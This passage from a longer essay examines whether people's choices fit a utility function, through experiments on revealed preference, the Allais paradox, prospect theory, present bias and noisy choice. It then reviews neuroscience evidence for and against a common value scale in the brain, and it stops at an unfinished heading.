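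One reader asked where identities come from and why people prefer some to others. One answer in the discussion was that people adopt identities that fit the ones they already have, starting with whatever their brains found rewarding in the past. Once an identity is strong, some people keep it even under torture. Explaining identities this way makes the theory more complete but harder to test. If a person changes direction, we can say that she was following a deeper identity all along, much as an economist can always find a utility function that fits what someone has already done.

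An agent can steer and still have a utility function. Keramati and Gutkin's hungry rat steers towards a set point for its body, and they proved that this maximises a definite quantity. We could try to treat an identity as another set point, with a utility that falls as a person moves away from it. But the rat's health depends on how much salt is actually in its body, while a woman who thinks of herself as a good doctor can get closer to her set point either by becoming a better doctor or by never finding out what happened to her patients.

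## Whether people choose consistently enough to have a utility function

A woman who protects her picture of herself as a good doctor may have a complicated utility function, or she may have none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about her choices, so experimenters can test them without knowing her motives. They have learned most about transitivity, completeness and independence. Continuity is harder to test, because it concerns probabilities too small to use in an experiment.

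Violating transitivity is worse for the model than violating independence, because it leaves a person with no ranking for a utility function to represent. Someone who violates only independence still ranks her options, and a function can represent that ranking, but it won't be an average of utilities weighted by probability.

### Two visits to a café

Suppose a customer spends £10 in a café on each of two days. On the first day tea costs £1 and cake costs £2, and she buys 2 teas and 4 cakes. On the second day the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 teas and 2 cakes.

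On the first day, 4 teas and 2 cakes would have cost only £8, leaving her £2, but she chose 2 teas and 4 cakes, so she seems to prefer that combination. On the second day, 2 teas and 4 cakes would also have cost £8, but she chose 4 teas and 2 cakes. No utility function can score each combination above the other. Her choices can be reconciled with maximizing utility only if her tastes changed overnight or she doesn't want more tea and cake.

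Economists call the general form of this test the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It also detects longer loops, such as preferring one purchase to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases contain no such contradiction, some utility function fits those purchases.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that they would receive the points in only one of them, with equal chances. A point usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed between decisions.

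Few people are perfectly consistent over many decisions, so Choi and colleagues measured how far each person's budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The café customer scores 0.8, because the combinations she passed over cost 80% of what she spent. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced a stricter test of 50 decisions each.

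Younger people scored 5.1 percentage points higher for consistency than older people, and people with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than people with low incomes. The gap was 2.6 points between more and less educated people, and 2.4 points between men and women. Households also had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed their money, and this hardly changed when Choi and colleagues allowed for other differences between households. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency reflects poor decision-making and not just unusual tastes.

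But a high score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who puts every point in the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, even though she often buys the more expensive of two equally likely payments. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's decisions, with the accounts swapped, and tested the two sets together. The average score then fell to 0.733.

So most people come fairly close to maximising something in this task. But the test allows any ranking, including one that violates the independence axiom.

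### Allais's two questions

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in 1953 with a pair of choices. The first is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

| | 500 million francs | 100 million francs | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 100% | – |
| **B** | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **C** | – | 11% | 89% |
| **D** | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u(100) and u(500) for the utilities of the two prizes. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

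u(100) > 0.1 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.1 × u(500).

If she prefers D to C, she must have

0.1 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100).

These contradict each other whatever the two utilities are. The questions differ only in that A and B each include an 89% chance of 100 million, while C and D each include an 89% chance of nothing instead. Under independence, changing a part that both options share shouldn't change which one she prefers.

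A defender can redescribe the outcomes, as with the last apple. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than getting nothing after a long shot, so the two outcomes deserve different utilities. This is a reasonable account of why people choose A and D, but it works less well for people who choose B and C, who violate independence in the opposite direction.

The share of people who make Allais's choices varies widely between experiments. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile. When Conlisk asked students in 1989 about hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% made Allais's choices and 7% made the opposite ones. When Huck and Müller offered students small amounts of real money in 2012, 7% made Allais's choices and 1% made the opposite ones. In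 one 2016 experiment by Baillon and others, 3% made Allais's choices and 56% made the opposite ones.

Blavatskyy and colleagues traced these differences partly to how experimenters set up the question. Allais's pattern is more common when the prizes are large and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It is also about 13.5 percentage points more common when people see each option as a single lottery rather than as a series of steps or a set of frequencies. The opposite pattern tends to appear when the risky option moves equal amounts of probability to the top prize and to nothing. In Allais's original question, ten times as much probability moves to the top prize as to nothing.

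Someone who tossed a coin for each question would fit expected utility half the time, so the 50% rate among Conlisk's students is little evidence for the model. The 92% rate in Huck and Müller's laboratory is much better evidence. The fragility of Allais's pattern only partly helps the model's defenders, since a person who reverses the pattern violates the same condition.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied a simpler case in 1979. Most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But if both probabilities are divided by four, many prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and it also violates independence.

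Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces utilities with a value function v, and probabilities with decision weights w. A common version, which Tak and colleagues also use in part, is

v(x) = x^ρ for a gain of x, and −λx^ρ for a loss of x

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

A chance p of gaining x is then worth w(p) × v(x). The number ρ is usually below 1, so each extra pound adds less value than the last, and λ is usually above 1, so losses count for more than gains. If λ is 2, for example, a person will turn down an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. The numbers α and β determine how far the weights differ from the probabilities.

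Take ρ = 0.88, α = 0.65 and β = 1. A 1% chance then gets a weight of about 7%, and an 80% chance gets a weight of about 69%, while certainty keeps its full weight. If we rescale the values so that 4,000 is worth 1, then 3,000 is worth about 0.78:

| Option | Weight × value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 × 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.69 × 1 | 0.69 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 × 0.78 | 0.23 |
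| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 × 1 | 0.26 |

The theory predicts that people will choose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, as Kahneman and Tversky found. This is because the weight people give an outcome falls a lot when its probability drops from 100% to 80%, and very little when it drops from 25% to 20%.

Prospect theory defines gains and losses as changes from a reference point, which is often what the person already has. So the same final bank balance can be a gain to one person and a loss to another, and an experimenter can sometimes change people's choices by describing a gain as a smaller loss. A utility function can fit such choices if it assigns utility to changes as well as to final amounts, but a defender of the rational-agent model then has to specify the reference point before seeing the choice.

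Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 20 questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to support prospect theory. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and 81% of the effects replicated when the researchers analysed each country separately.

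This replication was unusually successful, and it shows that the original answers weren't peculiar to a few students in the 1970s. But Ruggeri and colleagues deliberately kept the original method, including the hypothetical choices and particular numbers that Blavatskyy and colleagues found to matter.

### Now and later

People's choices can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a woman gives full weight to money she gets immediately and a weight of 0.7 to money she gets at any later date. If she can have 100 now or 120 in a week, the first is worth 100 to her and the second 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she takes the 100. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth 70 and 84, so she plans to wait for the 120. But once the year has passed, she can have the 100 immediately, so she changes her mind and takes it.

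Economists call this present bias, which is different from impatience. Someone who values money 20% less for each week of delay would also take 100 now over 120 in a week, because 120 × 0.8 is 96. But she would have planned to take the 100 even a year earlier, because the discount for that year applies equally to both payments.

The woman with present bias has a consistent ranking of dated payments on any one day, but her ranking changes from one day to the next, like that of the woman who arranges on Monday to break a promise and backs out on Tuesday. We can restore consistency by counting the date of the choice as part of the outcome. But this misses that she may see the change coming and, acting on today's ranking, pay a bank to lock the money away so that she can't act on a later one.

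The evidence on whether people choose consistently over time depends on what they are choosing. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found little present bias when people chose between payments of money, and considerably more when they chose when to do tedious work. This makes sense because money that arrives today needn't be spent today, while putting off a boring task brings immediate relief.

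Present bias also seems to be separate from Allais's paradox. *Is it All Connected?* compared people's attitudes to risk with their choices over time and found that risk-averse people treated delay differently from others. Once it controlled for risk aversion, other attitudes to risk were not significantly related to choices over time. So correcting a single flaw in people's reasoning may not be enough to make them fit the model.

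### Asking the same question again

People also contradict themselves more simply, by giving different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and repeated some pairs three times, with other questions in between. Ninety percent of participants changed their answer at least once.

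Participants who changed their answers might have forgotten what they said before, made a slip, or been in a different mood. So Agranov and Ortoleva also asked some questions three times in a row, after telling participants that they would. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question. Almost all the changes came in questions they called hard, where neither lottery was clearly better. When they ran one such question with prizes ten times as large, half of the participants still varied their answers.

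Many of these people varied their answers on purpose. The experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen answer, so someone who picked lottery A twice and lottery B once in effect gave herself a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers said they did so deliberately, typically citing hedging or diversifying. In some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to have a coin toss decide between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once.

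Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for that coin toss. If A has an expected utility of 10 and B of 8, the toss has an expected utility of 9, so she should take A. If A and B are equally good, the toss is as good as either, and she has no reason to pay for it.

Some people also do this outside laboratories. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a study of German university admissions in which applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would count. 14% of them submitted differing rankings, though they had no strategic reason to do so.

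People who want to randomise may rank all their options but violate independence, so that they can prefer a mixture of the two lotteries to either one. In line with this, Agranov and Ortoleva found that the participants who varied their answers were more likely to make Allais's choices. Alternatively, people may sometimes be unable to rank the two lotteries at all, which would violate completeness, and use chance to avoid having to.

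Agranov and Ortoleva's later paper, *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), gives some support to the second interpretation. Most participants chose to randomise in most questions. When the choice was between a certain sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, participants on average wanted to randomise for every certain sum between $5.30 and $12. Under the rational-agent model, a person should be indifferent at one sum and have a definite preference on either side of it. A range of nearly $7 is large for a lottery worth $10 on average. But a person who can rank every option and likes mixtures could produce the same range, so it doesn't prove that participants' preferences are incomplete.

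### How noise can imitate a violation

Defenders of the model have a good reply to much of this evidence. People get tired, misread numbers and press the wrong key, so perhaps each person has a stable utility function and her choices scatter around it. Economists usually express this by adding a random error to the expected utility of each option and assuming that she picks whichever total is higher. With a common choice of errors, the probability that she picks A over B is

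P(A) = σ(τ[EU(A) − EU(B)]),

where σ is the function that turned the pigeon's preferences into probabilities, and τ measures how accurately she chooses. The larger the difference between the options, the fewer mistakes she makes.

Under this formula, people whose preferences satisfy independence can still show the common ratio effect. Suppose everyone prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, by 2 units of utility, and τ is 1. Then σ(2), or 88%, of them choose the certain 3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, to 0.5. Only σ(0.5), or 62%, then choose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000, because people make more errors when the options are closer in expected utility.

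If the errors in the two questions are independent, about 0.88 × 0.38 = 33% of people choose the certain 3,000 in the first question and the chance of 4,000 in the second. Only 0.12 × 0.62 = 7% do the opposite. An experimenter would see a strong common ratio effect, even though everyone has the same utility function and departs from it only by accident.

The result depends on where the noise is. In an alternative theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person's utility function itself varies from moment to moment, perhaps with her mood, but she always applies it correctly. Each of these temporary functions satisfies independence, so the share of people who choose the safer option must be the same in both questions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, think this is the better way to add noise to expected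 utility. They object that under the formula above, a person can choose a lottery that is worse in every respect, and that her momentary ranking, with errors included, almost never satisfies independence.

They also warn that if we allow arbitrary noise, hardly any pattern of choices would count against expected utility. This is another version of the problem that a utility function can be made to fit any behavior. Anyone who defends the theory by blaming errors has to say in advance how large the errors should be and which way they should go.

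### Telling errors from preferences

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose counting a violation only when more than half choose the certain 3,000 and more than half then choose the chance of 4,000. Noise can reduce a majority from 88% to 62%, but in the usual models it can't reduce it below half. They applied this test to the 143 experiments collected in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022). By the usual standard, 78% of these show a common ratio effect. By the stricter one, 41% do, and 7% show the reverse.

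The stricter test can still go wrong when people in a group have different utility functions. Suppose 60% of them prefer the safer option by 4 units in the first question, and the other 40% prefer the riskier one by 40 units. With τ at 1, about 59% of the group choose the safer option. Once we divide the probabilities by four, the first group prefers the safer option by only 1 unit, and more than a quarter of its members choose the riskier one by mistake. The second group still prefers the riskier option by 10 units and makes almost no mistakes. The share choosing the safer option falls to 44%, so the majority now chooses the riskier one, even though nobody's preferences violate independence.

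Experimenters can also ask people to name amounts of money instead of making choices. They can ask how large a prize would make a 90% chance of it as good as $27 for certain, and then how large a prize would make a 9% chance of it as good as a 10% chance of $27. Someone who maximises expected utility would, without errors, name the same amount both times. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 900 people and found no systematic common ratio preference. But the method depends on assumptions about the errors people make in naming amounts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that if the errors are in utility, as in the formula above, the average amounts can differ widely even for people who maximise expected utility.

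The most convincing test is to examine one person's choices at a time. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times, and recorded how long they took. Every student contradicted themselves at least once. In the choices used to test expected utility, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

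Response times help because people decide faster when one option seems much better. Suppose a student picks A more often than B. She may prefer A. Or she may prefer B, but be subject to lopsided errors that often make A look slightly better. In that case her choices of A would be slow, because the options seem close, and at least some of her choices of B would be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore concluded that she prefers A only if, for every time t,

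P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t).

P(A) is the share of the repetitions on which she chose A, and F_A(t) is the share of those choices she made within time t. The test requires that, for every t, she chose A within time t at least as often as she chose B. If so, every model in a very broad family that fits her data implies that she prefers A, whatever the shape of her utility function or her errors; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

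It gave an answer in 89% of cases. In one of the three common ratio problems, 61% of participants preferred the riskier lottery when neither option was certain, but only 9% did when the safer one was certain to pay. The other two problems gave similar results. Two of the three problems modelled on Allais's also showed a significant but smaller effect, with 52% against 37% in one of them.

This is strong evidence that errors around an expected-utility function can't explain everything. It does depend on the well-established link between decision speed and strength of preference, and the participants were all students answering questions close to the classic ones.

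### Away from the classic numbers

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tried a much wider range of numbers with 2,102 people. They linked three choices:

| Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|
| $27 for certain | 90% chance of $35 |
| $27 for certain | 9% chance of $35 and 90% chance of $27 |
| 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 |

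Someone who maximises expected utility chooses the safer option in all three rows or the riskier option in all three. The first and third rows together test for the common ratio effect, and the second and third test for Allais's paradox. The riskier option in the second row is a mixture of the two options in the first, so comparing those rows shows whether people like mixtures.

McGranaghan and colleagues found both classic effects when they used numbers close to the classic ones. Across much of the rest of the range, they found a modest common ratio effect, a pronounced reversal of Allais's pattern and a liking for mixtures. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory in its usual form can explain this combination. But even the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, and the researchers estimated that about half of the variation in people's answers was noise.

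Joshua Peterson and colleagues also used machine learning to search for a better theory. In 2021, they collected people's choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them. Networks that calculated each gamble's value separately, as expected utility and prospect theory do, predicted choices less accurately than networks in which a gamble's value could depend on the other gamble in the pair. In the most successful theory they could express in psychological terms, people can use different value and weighting functions for different pairs.

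If how much a person values a gamble depends on what she compares it with, no fixed utility function over gambles can fully describe her choices. But some of what looks like an effect of context may be noise. Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that Peterson's online participants were close to indifferent even when one gamble was plainly better. A network trained on laboratory choices predicted the online choices much better once Thomas and colleagues added noise to it. So even with a large dataset, researchers still have to decide what counts as an error.

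### What would settle the question

The best experiment would combine these methods. Researchers would ask each person the same questions many times, with real payments and a wide range of prizes, probabilities and delays, and record how long each answer took. They could then fit an expected-utility function with noise to half of each person's choices, and compare its predictions of the other half with those of prospect theory and of models in which choices depend on context.

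No theory can perfectly predict someone who chooses differently when asked the same question again. If she picks A on 8 of 11 occasions, even the best prediction will be right only 73% of the time. If her utility function came close to that accuracy on questions unlike those used to estimate it, defenders of the model could fairly call the remaining errors noise. If other models consistently predicted her choices better, her departures from expected utility would be systematic. The result may well differ from person to person, and the model may fit choices about small purchases better than choices about rare risks.

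Even a clear result would not show which of a person's departures from the model are mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying risky choices that a person could improve. The first looks for specific misunderstandings, the second uses her stated confidence, and the third checks whether she behaves the same way in a related task where doing so is objectively worse. The three methods picked out different choices. Researchers could also show people their own contradictions and see whether they want to change their answers.

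## Whether the brain compares options on a single scale

Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether the brain scores options on a single scale. They have therefore recorded neurons, scanned people's brains and studied patients with brain damage.

Every animal has to choose between options that have little in common. A monkey that is both thirsty and tired, for example, has to choose between walking to a stream and resting. The case for a single scale is that the brain could compare such options by giving each a number on that scale and choosing the one with the larger number. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency.

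Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally compare options in a common currency. Under their strict definition, each option must have its own value, which stays the same whatever else is available, and the values of unlike things must be directly comparable.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported evidence that the brain compares options on a single scale. They let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), they found neurons that assign values to different goods on a common scale.

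Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If we measure value in drops of apple juice, a drop of grape juice is worth 3. Offered one drop of grape or two of apple, the monkey takes the grape. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of cells, which would track different things in this choice:

| Type of cell | What its activity tracks | In this example |
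|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one of the offers | 3 for the grape, or 2 for the apple |
| Chosen value | The value of the offer the monkey takes | 3 |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey takes | Grape |

Activity in these cells didn't depend on which side each juice was on or how the monkey moved to get it. The activity of the chosen-value cells looks most like a common currency, because it tracks the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. But it reflects the result of the decision, so the monkey can't have used it to decide. The offer-value cells are the candidates for that role.

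WashU Medicine notes that the 2006 experiment left open whether the neurons cause choices. Later experiments suggest that they do. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the area disrupted the comparison between juices without changing the value of either offer. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used light to switch off a similar area in mice. This erratically changed the rate at which the mice traded one juice for another and made their choices more variable.

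### Brain scans

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 studies that had scanned a total of 3,857 people. The scanners measured blood oxygen, a rough guide to how active the neurons in an area are. Two areas stood out. One was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobe near the midline, and the other was the striatum, deeper in the brain:

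| | Studies where activity rose with value (200) | Studies where activity fell with value (77) |
|---|---|---|
| **Found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex** | 56% | 16% |
| **Found it in the striatum** | 73% | 29% |

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the lower striatum responded to money and to basic rewards such as juice, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

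A brain area can seem to track value when it tracks how much is at stake. Suppose an area's activity is 10 when someone wins or loses £10 and 0 when nothing happens. An experiment with only wins would show activity rising with value, even though activity falls as losses shrink. Bartra and colleagues found this pattern in parts of the striatum and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex toward the side of the brain. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity mostly rose with value.

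*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) tested the two explanations directly in 18 people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex depended significantly on value (p = 0.022) but not on salience (p = 0.29), which is how much an outcome stands out, whether good or bad. Activity in the lower striatum depended on both. So salience probably can't explain the frontal signal, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a small effect of salience.

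Scans can't show that money and juice share a scale, because one area may contain separate neurons for each. Bartra and colleagues treated findings within 10 millimetres of a given point as being in the same place. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, add that combining very different tasks may distort the list of areas involved. It is also unclear whether any such scale extends beyond goods and money. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, call it an open question whether the ventromedial prefrontal cortex handles social and economic decisions by the same mechanism.

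### People with frontal damage

If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex held the brain's only scale of value, people with damage there should choose inconsistently. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested whether such patients made choices that contradicted each other. The patients did so more often than other people, and the researchers concluded that the area is critical to choosing what one values most.

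But a patient could contradict herself either because she has no consistent ranking or because her ranking changes from one choice to the next. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. Kable had also worked on the 2011 study.

One study tested 13 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each person chose between two artworks, two chocolate bars or two gambles at a time. Each category had five items, which made ten possible pairs, and each pair appeared 15 times.

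Suppose a patient has a complete ranking of three paintings every time she chooses, but the ranking varies. She picks A over B 12 times out of 15, and B over C 12 times out of 15. Her rankings can put B above A only 20% of the time, and C above B only 20% of the time. In the remaining 60% or more, A is above B and B is above C, so A must be above C. Apart from chance variation, she should therefore pick A over C at least 9 times out of 15. In general, her choices must satisfy

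P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If she picked A over C only 3 times, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. The test is demanding because, with five items, only 5% of all possible patterns of choice satisfy every inequality of this kind.

None of the 13 patients significantly violated these inequalities in any category. The few violations came from people without ventromedial damage, mostly when choosing between gambles. But the patients' choices were more variable. In a model fitted to choices and response times, random variation was 0.12 for the patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for people with other frontal damage. In a separate set of pairs that appeared only once, the researchers found the kind of contradiction earlier studies had reported. About 10% of the patients' choices went against their overall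 ranking, compared with 6% for healthy people.

So the damage seems to make people's rankings less stable without destroying their ability to rank. Yu and colleagues suggest that several regions contribute to valuation and can partly compensate for each other. This fits *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021), which argues that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced, and suggests that its more general role may be to represent the structure of a task or situation.

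Damage to the middle of the frontal lobe can improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, asked people to pick the option more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, while people with this damage showed less bias. This would be hard to explain if the region only calculated the value of each option accurately.

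### Pleasure as the common measure

The common currency might also be something people feel. *On Valence*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, discusses the view that we make intuitive decisions by valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings. On this view, a woman deciding between a swim and a nap imagines each and chooses the one that feels better to imagine. In *Pleasure and Desire*, about his 2025 book, Carruthers argues that valence plays a role in almost every decision and that common-sense explanations of action overlook this.

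Part of his evidence is that the same things affect very different feelings. Paracetamol, for example, makes physical and emotional pain less unpleasant and also dulls pleasure. We would expect this if these feelings share an ingredient, but a drug could also act on several separate systems.

Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism's survival and reproduction, and rejects the theory that it is a kind of command, such as "more of this!" On his theory, a feeling can be wrong, as when a sugary drink feels better than it is for the person drinking it. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav goes further and proposes that feeling is the only form of value that drives action.

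Patients with ventromedial damage are a problem for the simplest version of this view. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports that these patients kept choosing actions that produced a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Yet their ratings of the food's pleasantness were normal, so something other than their reported feelings must have guided their choices. Carruthers could answer that rating a food isn't the same as imagining eating it while deciding, or that the patients were acting out of habit, which his claim about intuitive decisions may not cover. Berridge and Robinson's rats enjoyed sugar but wouldn't go and get it, which also suggests that any feeling that drives choice differs from the pleasure of having something.

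### Why a value signal might not be one

Hayden and Niv accept that neurons respond more to some options than to others, but they doubt that these responses represent value. A monkey that sees a sign of its favourite juice also pays more attention and prepares to move faster, and the neurons may be responding to those changes instead. Researchers calculate the juice's value from the monkey's choices, so anything that influences those choices will also be correlated with value.

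A neuron's response to a reward can also depend on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when it was the worse reward C. On a common scale, B would have the same value in both cases. Hayden and Niv think such neurons track which option the animal prefers. That preference would be the result of a comparison, and wouldn't show how the animal made it.

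Defenders of the common currency explain this dependence differently. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, so it may adjust its response to the range of values available. Suppose the maximum is 20 spikes a second, and in one session the grape offers are worth up to 10 and the apple offers up to 5. The grape neurons will fire 2 spikes per unit of value and the apple neurons 4. A grape offer worth 4 then produces 8 spikes, and an apple offer worth 3 produces 12. A monkey that compared only the spikes would wrongly take the apple.

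*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the range of offers didn't affect which juice monkeys preferred, so their brains must correct for the range before they choose. This shows that neurons whose firing depends on the range of offers can support stable preferences, but also that the firing rate of the recorded neurons isn't a fixed measure of value.

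The 2022 stimulation experiment weakens another part of the critique, since if the stimulated activity were only a by-product of the decision, changing it shouldn't disrupt the comparison. But choosing between two juices is an unusually easy problem for monkeys, and a system that compares drinks might not be able to compare a drink with an hour's rest.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also argue that animals and people can choose without calculating values. Someone looking for a flat might choose the cheapest, and consider size only if two cost the same. In laboratory studies that let people choose what information to see, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next. Hayden and Niv mention shoppers who spend so long choosing a tin of tuna that the time is worth more than the money they could save. This mistake would be easy to avoid if the brain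 routinely put time and money on one scale.

Learning doesn't require a value for each option either. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal can try them and strengthen its tendency to press a lever whenever that lever gives more juice than the animal expected. It may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and always press the third lever. No other policy would get it more juice. But nothing it has stored shows that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

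In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found a mistake that this kind of learning would explain. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. Suppose the worse option in the first pair wins £1 a quarter of the time, so it is worth 25p on average, and the better option in the second pair loses £1 a quarter of the time, so it is worth −25p. When participants later chose between options like these, they tended to pick the one that lost money. It had been the better option in its own pair, and they seemed to have learned to prefer it without learning what it was worth.

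But when people expect to choose between options from different sets, they learn values that are closer to absolute, even if their experience with the options is otherwise the same. So the brain can probably build a more general scale when a task requires one. Hayden and Niv allow for this, but they deny that calculating values is the normal way to choose.

*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* responds to critics by dividing the idea into several claims. The brain might use a common currency while deciding or while learning, and it might use one to compare options or to settle competition between its systems. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a pigeon's urge to peck may not depend on what pecking brings, but could still compete with the bird's learned preference on a shared scale, as it does in the equation by Dayan and colleagues. Dividing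 the theory this way makes it more plausible but harder to refute, since evidence against one kind of currency doesn't rule out the others.

### One learner for each need

Alternatively, the brain may contain several learners, each with its own goal. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg et al., 2023) tested this idea in simulations. The artificial agents had to keep several bodily quantities near ideal levels by finding what they needed in their surroundings, which changed over time in some simulations.

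One kind of agent had a single learner that tried to maximise one overall measure of how well the agent met its needs, much like the rat in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The other kind had a separate learner, or module, for each need. Each module learned only from changes in its own quantity, and the modules competed to control what the agent did. The agents with modules were much better at keeping their bodies in balance, in both stable and changing surroundings. They also coped better as the number of needs grew.

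Dulberg and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to exploration. When a thirsty agent looks for water, it goes to places its hunger module would not have chosen, and that module may learn from the trip where food is. The agent therefore explores without any special instruction. A single learner has one overall plan and can get stuck in a routine that no longer works.

Modules can also represent the problem more efficiently. With five needs, each at one of four levels, an agent that learned about every combination separately would face 4⁵ = 1,024 cases, while five modules that each learned about one need would face 5 × 4 = 20 in total. The difference is smaller in practice because real learners can generalise from one case to similar ones, but it still grows with each added need.

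These simulations show that separate learners can work well, but they don't show that people have them. The simulated agents also still use a common scale, because they have to combine the modules' preferences to choose one act. A simple method is to add the modules' scores. If the hunger module gives going left 5 and going right 1, and the thirst module gives them 2 and 4, left wins by 7 to 5. But adding the scores assumes that a point of hunger counts as much as a point of thirst. Such an agent learns about each need separately and puts them on one scale only when it chooses.

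### Why a scale and a utility function are different things

A common scale in the brain wouldn't show that a person has a stable utility function. Suppose a woman's brain scores a concert at 6 and a dinner at 5 on Monday. On Tuesday it scores the same concert at 4 and the same dinner at 5, though nothing relevant has changed. She compares them on one scale both times, but no fixed function fits her choices. The patients with ventromedial damage may be an extreme case of this.

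A renter can choose consistently without comparing flats on a single scale. Suppose she always rents the cheapest flat and uses size only to break ties. She never combines price and size into one value, but she can still rank any list of flats from best to worst without contradicting herself, and an economist could assign numbers that match her ranking.

### Testing whether values add up

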